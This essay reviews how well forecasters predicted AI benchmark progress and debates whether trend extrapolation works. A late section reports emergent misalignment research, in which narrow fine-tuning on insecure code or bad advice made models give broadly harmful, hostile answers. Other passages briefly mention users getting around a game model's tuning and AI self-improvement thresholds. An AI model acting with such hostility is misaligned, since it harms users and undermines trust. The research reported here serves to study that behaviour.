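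He had written down his reasoning, so he could check that too. For MATH, he had listed possible improvements, such as better prompts and more training on mathematics, and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 19. He estimated that 11 points came from GPT-4's size and training text, and eight from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions that reached the right answer. He had forgotten that new models would be trained on more text as well as being larger. The gains he listed would have brought the score to about 64%, but his median forecast was above 69.6%. He had also looked at the overall trend in scores, which probably made up for what the list left out.

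### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who are people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests. They made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer by 2025. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what then happened in AI. (QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.)

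| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But forecast errors on different AI tasks are probably correlated, so these four errors are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

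Some of the superforecasters' errors came from not knowing the latest results. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage, around July, their 95th percentile for MATH was only 55%, because they didn't know about Minerva. The record on MATH passed 55% within a year. The experts may have done better partly because they had heard of Minerva in time.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts' forecasts were more optimistic about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

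Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. There was weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, but not that it beat extending the trend. The institute notes that many of the questions suited the simple rules, because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

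### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people for their forecasts of AI progress in 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). During that time OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best scores on some of the benchmarks in the survey. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result.

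| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

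(On RE-Bench, 1 is the level of a human expert. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, and the share of intervals in that row may still refer to the old figure.)

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. The shares in the last column, weighted by the number of intervals, average 81%, almost exactly what calibrated forecasters would achieve. However, the 684 intervals concern only five results. If the best Cybench score had been 60%, many more intervals on that question would have contained it, and the same forecasts would have produced a higher average.

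The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was nearly perfect because it combined forecasts from people who had seen the o3 score with forecasts from people who hadn't. The median was about 30% below the eventual result for forecasts made before the o3 announcement, and about 10% above it for those made afterwards.

Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained that figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, when the correct value was about $6.4 billion, but a forecast that revenue would triple from the correct value would still have been only $19.2 billion.

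Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many doubted that a model could give a novice much useful help with such weapons.

Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. That group forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

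### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming competitions. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts' median forecast was 14% for the end of 2026 and 33% for 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

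The benchmark's makers keep changing the problems, but the question asks for the best score on any set, so lower scores by later models on later sets would not make the forecast correct. However, a reader pointed out in a comment under the article that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, whereas the best earlier models had solved one each, and not all the same one. The experts' forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

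A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. If ten equally good models each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one would solve at least five is 39%. The models' attempts aren't independent, and GPT-5.2 was probably better than its predecessors. Still, the best result among many models and problem sets depends partly on luck, and a forecaster who thinks only about the typical new model will guess too low.

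In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year, meaning the length of software task that models could complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. The horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

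The median expert's forecast implied that the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, doubling every 216 days. METR's original trend was a doubling every 207 days, and the horizon had been growing much faster than that for over a year. The forecast was therefore close to an extrapolation of the older, slower trend, though the experts may not have arrived at it that way.

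In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made ten forecasts about what AI would do by the end of the year. For each of five subjects, she chose an easier task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing and a harder one with a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models. Models had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 mathematical olympiad. They had probably also made a simple visual novel, a kind of story game.

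One of the harder tasks was writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, but several people told Cotra they doubted the systems could explain the work well enough to publish it. Nobody had shown an AI organising a wedding, and she was not convinced that one had organised a child's birthday party.

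Cotra concluded that models were reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of tasks completed is weaker evidence for this than her conclusion suggests. Her probabilities imply that models would do five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if progress were steady. By then they had done between two and four, depending on how one scores the doubtful cases.

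### Forecasts that expected too much

The best-documented overestimate comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that the quantities it had predicted were changing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario places a year away would take about 18 months.

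The shortfall counts against a view that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, held. Scenario writers may deliberately choose an extreme case instead of making a forecast, but co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

The 65% also mixes different kinds of error. The AI Futures Project made its forecast before a METR study found that AI tools were slowing programmers down, and it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. It later estimated that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. Correcting this starting value lowers the grade even if progress during the year went as predicted. Revenue, however, was higher than the scenario predicted, and one of the graders wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts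 that the gap had widened since the grading.

Kokotajlo had also published a scenario in 2021 covering the years to 2026. It was very accurate overall, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists several errors. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

*2025 in AI predictions* collects bolder claims that turned out false. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize math problems during 2025. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of the year. He defined this as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Such lists don't measure bias, because the claims aren't chosen at random and a calibrated forecaster's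 60% predictions are wrong 40% of the time. An analysis of earlier AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that its users, too, had expected more progress than there was.

### Which failures the record shows

The next table counts the forecasts above that gave a median for a measurable AI capability and either have a final result or have already been overtaken by actual results.

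| Forecasts | Questions | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| AI Digest survey, late 2024 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, late 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 3 |

Thirteen of the 16 forecasts were too low, though two of those, for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, missed by almost nothing. If the forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too low or too high, the chance of 13 or more being too low would be about 1%. But they aren't independent, because six of them are about MATH or MMLU, and questions within a round cover the same year of progress. The evidence is closer to five observations, one per round, than to 16. Four of the five rounds leaned towards underestimating progress, which is suggestive but could easily happen by chance. Underestimation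 was severe for language benchmarks in 2021 and 2022 and has been milder since.

This bias is hard to correct for. Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low by 24 points on average. Adding 24 points to the AI Digest medians would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, but it would have put FrontierMath at 64% instead of 40.7% and SWE-bench Verified at an impossible 112%. Even with the SWE-bench Verified figure capped at 100%, the average error on the four benchmarks would have risen from 10 points to 14. A correction works only to the extent that the bias stays the same from one round to the next, and forecasters who have been surprised adjust on their own, sometimes too far, as the respondents who saw o3's result on FrontierMath did.

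The evidence for overly narrow intervals comes mostly from the same early years. Two of the four results that Hypermind forecast fell outside its 90% intervals, when fewer than one would be expected. By late 2024 respondents' intervals for benchmarks were about right on average, though those for revenue were much too narrow.

Of these projects, only the Persuasion Tournament has a published comparison with simple forecasting rules, and most of its 38 questions weren't about AI benchmarks. Predicting no change would have done poorly on the benchmarks. On all five in the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was closer to the result than the earlier best score was, even if o3 is included in that score. Extending a trend is harder to beat, but several of these benchmarks were so new that they had hardly any trend to extend, so we can't tell from this record whether people forecast AI benchmarks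 better than a fitted line does. The Epoch Capabilities Index does have a long enough history, and a line refitted after the 2024 break came within a point or so of the best score in September 2026.

The choice of benchmarks affects all of these results. Organisers tend to ask about tests that are new, difficult and widely discussed. Scores on such tests start low, and developers work hard to raise them. On the less widely discussed test of altered images, progress was slower than Hypermind's forecasters expected. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning experts to predict when AI would reach a wide variety of milestones, and their answers were reasonably well calibrated overall. According to Planned Obsolescence's account of the survey, progress was slower than the experts expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. For example, they expected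 AI to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, and it did so in 2021.

A set of questions weighted towards robotics could therefore have made forecasters look biased in the opposite direction. Cotra notes a similar effect in her own list. She chose tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### Abilities that nobody had named

Every forecast in this record is about something somebody had already thought of, whether a benchmark, a medal, a risk rating or a company's revenue. Even the scenarios, which come closest to predicting new kinds of ability, consist of events their writers could describe. We can learn a good deal from this record about how well people predict scores on named tests, but almost nothing about whether they could have listed the abilities that GPT-3's users found after its release.

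Such forecasts don't fit the usual format, because organisers have to write the question and the rules for deciding the answer before the forecasters see either. Questions can also go out of date before the answers are known. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk that its models could manipulate people's opinions. In April 2025 OpenAI removed that category from its framework, so the organisers had to leave the question unanswered.

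## What a surprise is evidence of

Forecasting records leave out abilities that nobody had named beforehand, so anyone who wants to learn from them has to reason from the surprises. Several researchers have done this, and they mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what the facts imply for trends.

### The case against extrapolation

A single task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. Ganguli and colleagues use this to explain how surprises can coexist with a smooth scaling law. For example, GPT-3's small versions failed at three-digit addition. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version was right 80% of the time.

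Ganguli and colleagues worry most about abilities that nobody has looked for. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, tuned GPT-3 only for the game, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. The researchers also gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, though they think nobody should use a language model for this. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the rate at which the model wrongly predicted reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

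Bowman describes a developer who trains a larger model as "buying a mystery box". The developer can confidently expect valuable new capabilities, but can't confidently predict which ones or what precautions they will require. However, both papers treat general progress as predictable. The first of Bowman's eight points is that models predictably get more capable with investment. Ganguli and colleagues think this predictability is part of the problem, because it encourages companies to keep building models whose particular abilities they can't foresee.

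Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject extrapolation. In 2024 they argued that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word, which hardly matters to users, and that no similar law governs new abilities. They also argued that a trend line doesn't show when the trend will end. Aeroplanes stopped getting faster in the 1970s and processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, largely because manufacturers decided that more speed wasn't worth the cost. Nobody could tell from the curve whether language models had a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left or none at all.

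Their first point is too strong, because averages of benchmark scores have also followed trends, though less closely than training loss. Their second point is right. The trend did break within three months of their article, but upwards, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, describe how quickly industry opinion then changed. Most people had expected scaling to continue, until three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Yet the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising, and much faster than it had before reasoning models appeared. Extending a line through the latest scores would have been a better guide to progress than industry opinion.

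### The case for extrapolation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended extrapolation in a 2021 written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Christiano argued from history that extending a trend works extraordinarily well compared with other ways of forecasting. He expected it to work best in large industries, where many people make small improvements to the same thing. He thought big jumps happen mostly in areas where few people have been working.

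Another participant in the discussion made the condition more explicit, saying that a measure should improve more smoothly the more effort people put into improving it and the more steadily that effort grows. Developers put enormous effort into training loss and benchmark averages, but nobody was trying to improve GPT-2's French. Christiano had made a similar point in 2018, writing that evolution changes gradually on what it selects for but can change very rapidly in other respects. This version of the reply therefore leads us to expect surprises among the by-products of training. It gives no reason to expect smooth progress in abilities that nobody is trying to improve, including harmful ones.

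In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman took Christiano's side. He pointed out that the research group AI Impacts had searched hard for big jumps in the history of technology. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case, he said, but even then the hydrogen bomb brought large further gains in military power per dollar over the following decade. Progress in computer games and on defined benchmarks had been quite continuous.

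Yudkowsky accepted that an established curve would often continue for a few more years. He doubted that anyone could tell beforehand which curve mattered, and thought people usually found a suitable one afterwards. One of his examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. By Christiano's estimate, Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero, a successor from 2017, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is

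3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress in about five years,

or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano settled on about ten. He agreed that this was a big jump, and explained it by how little effort had gone into Go before DeepMind took an interest.

The explanation is plausible, but a forecaster can use it only if they know in advance which fields have had too little effort. In 2024 the trend broke in one of the best-funded fields. A defender of the explanation could say that few people had been working on that way of training models to reason, but it would have been much harder to say so beforehand.

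### How much one surprise tells us

Suppose that a forecaster predicts a new model's scores on 200 tasks, and call a result a surprise if it misses the forecast by more than a margin she set beforehand. On one hypothesis, each task has a 2% chance of producing a surprise. On the other, the chance is 20%. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one surprise is

1 − 0.98^200 = 98.2% on the first hypothesis

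1 − 0.80^200 = almost exactly 100% on the second.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. Here the ratio is 1/0.982, or 1.02. Someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely and then learned only that there had been a surprise should raise the probability of the second from 50% to 50.4%.

The number of surprises is much more informative. The first hypothesis predicts about 4 and the second about 40. For exactly k surprises, the ratio in favour of the second is

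(0.20/0.02)^k × (0.80/0.98)^(200 − k)

| Evidence | Hypothesis it favours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| At least one surprise | 20% | 1.02 |
| Exactly 4 | 2% | About 19 trillion |
| Exactly 16 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Exactly 17 | 20% | 7 |
| Exactly 40 | 20% | More than 10^25 |

The huge ratios depend on the tasks being independent, which they rarely are, but we would still learn far more from a count than from a single example.

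Even 40 surprises in 200 tasks would not show that the average score is unpredictable. Suppose each surprising score is 30 points above its forecast and the other forecasts are exact. The average is then 6 points above its forecast. A forecaster who has seen this with earlier models can add 6 points next time. If the surprises are independent, their number will vary between models with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the average will typically be within about a point of the corrected forecast.

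This fails if the surprises come together. Compare two series of three models, each with 120 surprises in total:

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprises, first series | 39 | 44 | 37 |
| Error in the average | 5.9 points | 6.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Surprises, second series | 5 | 8 | 107 |
| Error in the average | 0.8 points | 1.2 points | 16.1 points |

The forecaster could correct for the errors in the first series but would be badly wrong about the third model in the second series. A critic who wants to extend the argument from single abilities to averages therefore needs evidence that surprises occur together. The 2024 break is such evidence, because one new method raised many scores. GPT-2's translation was startling, but it isn't evidence that surprises occur together.

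### Memorable cases

People retell examples of language model abilities because they are surprising. A typical article on the subject might mention GPT-2's translation, InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in other languages, and GPT-3's improvement when it wrote out its reasoning. Readers learn that there were at least three surprises, but not how many abilities developed as expected.

The evidence that a set of examples provides depends on how the writer found them as well as on what they are. In the example with 200 tasks, suppose a writer gives three surprises whenever there are at least three to choose from. The chance of there being at least three is 76% on the 2% hypothesis and almost 100% on the 20% hypothesis, so the article favours the 20% hypothesis by a factor of only 1.3. If someone had instead checked all 200 tasks and found exactly three surprises, the same three examples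 would favour the 2% hypothesis by more than 200 trillion to one.

Systematic counts avoid much of this problem. Wei and colleagues classed about a third of the BIG-Bench tasks as emergent, and Lourie, Hu and Cho found no smooth trend on 28 of their 46 tasks. These counts support the argument's claims about single tasks much better than famous examples do, although they describe the shapes of curves, not the errors in actual forecasts. They also include disappointments that rarely become stories, such as the BIG-Bench tasks on which no model beat chance.

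Some of the famous examples are also persuasive because they blur the difference between abilities nobody intended and abilities nobody could predict. CSET's explainer, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, points out that developers design only a network's simple structure and its training algorithm, and that everything the network learns to do is "discovered, not designed". Nearly all of a model's abilities, including those that improve smoothly and predictably, are therefore ones nobody set as a goal. An unintended ability is evidence about forecasting only if somebody also tried to predict it and couldn't.

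### Failed forecasts and missing ones

A forecast fails when someone gives a number or a probability and the result is far from it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs, if they kept improving at their recent rate, might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later. The early win counts directly against extrapolating that trend, because Bostrom had named the trend and estimated when it would lead to a win.

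If one forecasting method gave a result a 20% chance and another gave it 5%, the result favours the first by four to one. When nobody has made a forecast, we can't calculate such a ratio. GPT-3's developers didn't foresee how much it could learn from a few examples, which shows that their list of expected abilities was incomplete, but not that any curve they had drawn was wrong.

In the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, Ajeya Cotra asked in September 2021 whether Yudkowsky would bet that scores on the MATH benchmark would rise faster than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky was reluctant because he thought they might both start from the same trend line. He said he would rather bet on a portfolio of trends, since he expected some to break but didn't know which. Christiano said he would mostly look at how scores improved with model size. Neither settled on a number. By June 2022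 the best score was about four times what Hypermind's forecasters had predicted. Those forecasters had clearly failed, but the result doesn't show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky had the better method, although each could have cited it in support of his view.

Claims that more surprises are coming can have the same weakness. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two versions of the idea that ability grows with compute. The weak version is that error falls along a particular kind of curve, which an experiment could refute. The strong version is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that nothing could refute the strong version, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

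This also applies to the argument's third premise, that more unforeseen abilities are likely. But a forecaster could make that claim testable without naming the abilities. For example, she could predict that results on 20 to 60 of 200 listed tasks will differ from their forecasts by more than ten points. For abilities not on the list, she could predict how many new ones a team of testers will report within six months of a model's release, under agreed rules for what counts as new.

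### Hindsight

In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judge how likely each of several outcomes had been. He told some participants how the event had supposedly ended, giving different groups different endings. Participants who were told an ending tended to judge it more likely than those who were told none did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. They were largely unaware that knowing the ending had affected their judgment.

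This bias most obviously affects people who say they would have expected a surprising ability, as some did in reply to Jan Leike's question about InstructGPT. Yudkowsky similarly argued about trend lines that, after any event, someone can find a measure on which it looks like steady progress. Christiano answered that the Go graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That is a good defense of the graph, but the graph had not led people to expect AlphaGo so soon.

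Hindsight can also make critics of forecasting too harsh. To forecasters at the time, translation was one of very many things GPT-2 might have learned from its training text, and most of the others never became famous. Now that we know the text contained French phrases next to their translations, it seems obvious that the model would learn to translate a little, and forecasters who missed this look careless.

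Memory can also exaggerate surprise. During the debate, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. A reader later found that two forecasting sites had given it 64% and 65% shortly before the match. Yudkowsky may have had another forecast in mind. Both figures also date from after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over the European champion, so they don't show that anyone expected such a strong program a year earlier. The dispute would have been much shorter if both debaters had written down their own probabilities in 2015.

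### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a surprising result about language models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. They fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this narrow training could make a model broadly misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets round a model's refusals, because the fine-tuned model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

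Other researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from three different families. In one experiment, researchers left the original weights unchanged and produced the effect by training only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition built from one column and one row of numbers.

Before publishing their results, Betley and colleagues reportedly asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of several possible outcomes, including the real ones. Most are said to have found the real results very surprising. If the survey took place as described, it is better evidence than later recollections, because the respondents didn't know which outcomes had occurred. But it would be evidence only about what experts expect when they read a description. It wouldn't test forecasts based on fitted trends, because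 nobody had fitted a trend for this behaviour.

The effect has since become less mysterious. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also found that tuning shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training examples and the test questions. This resembles how tuning on English instructions affects the way a model follows French ones, through overlapping representations. Researchers can now forecast some details of the phenomenon, but they had to see the surprising result first to know what to forecast.

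A benchmark average would have been little help in predicting this case, because a model's scores on mathematics or law don't directly indicate how it will answer questions about power after someone fine-tunes it on insecure code. The case also doesn't count against forecasts of benchmark averages, because none of those forecasts covered this behavior.

### When one ability matters more than the average

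The argument is strongest when most of the possible harm comes from one ability that nobody is watching for. Suppose a model has 1,000 abilities, each with a score from 0 to 100. If one of them goes from 0 to 100 and the others don't change, the average rises by 0.1 points. No forecast of the average is accurate enough to reveal such a small difference, so a forecaster could be right about the average and have no warning of the only change that mattered. It doesn't help that errors on different tasks cancel out in the average, because a surprisingly poor score in chemistry doesn't make up for a surprising ability to break into computers.

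Some consequences may also depend on a threshold. Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear pile, in which each round of fissions sets off the next. If every 1,000 fissions cause 999 more, the reaction shrinks to about 0.005% of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If they cause 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A forecast of the multiplication factor that was off by 0.2% could therefore be wrong about whether the reaction grows or shrinks. Yudkowsky thought that AI systems able to improve themselves could behave like this. Christiano agreed that there might be such a threshold but expected years of warning, because systems that improved themselves slowly would come well before any that did so in hours. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but doubted that the gap would be so long.

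The average is still somewhat useful. Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, so a model that is weak at almost everything is less likely to have a dangerous skill that requires planning, programming and scientific knowledge. General progress can therefore help in deciding when to start looking for such skills, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is safe. For example, GPT-5.5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not reflect its unusual skill at cyber attacks.

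Some harms also follow trends. Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of the text their models produced rose smoothly with model size, so a forecaster who measured it in small models could have predicted more of it in large ones. This works only for harms that someone has thought to measure, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that even after training, a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities. A developer who takes this warning seriously has to search each new model for dangerous abilities, even if the forecast of its average score was accurate.

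### Wider forecasts in both directions

Distrust of trends is a reason to give wider ranges, but not by itself a reason to expect slow progress. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to score 50 on a test, and a model scoring above 70 would be dangerous. If her errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance of a score above 70 is 2.3%. If she decides the trend is less reliable than she thought and doubles the standard deviation to 20, that chance rises to 15.9%, and so does the chance of a score below 30.

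Narayanan and Kapoor doubted extrapolation, but they also claimed there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence. Their doubts can't support that claim, because if nobody knows which abilities the next tenfold increase in scale will bring, it is hard to rule any out with near certainty. Their confidence has to rest entirely on their separate arguments, which include the limited supply of good training text and models' poor results on unfamiliar kinds of task. The claim is only about scaling, so later progress from new training methods doesn't refute it.

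People who expect very fast progress can make the same mistake. Yudkowsky presented his view as uncertainty about a disorderly world, but Cotra objected that he was more confident than Christiano that powerful AI would come soon. Such confidence needs its own justification, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's.

The record of past forecasts could justify moving the middle of a forecast's range as well as widening it. Most forecasts of AI benchmark results that people recorded in advance were too low, though the misses were smaller in later rounds. Bowman cautiously concluded from the early ones that it was worth planning for the possibility that fast progress would continue. For a government deciding when a safety rule should take effect, that means preparing for a dangerous ability to arrive well before the median forecast date, even though it may also arrive much later.
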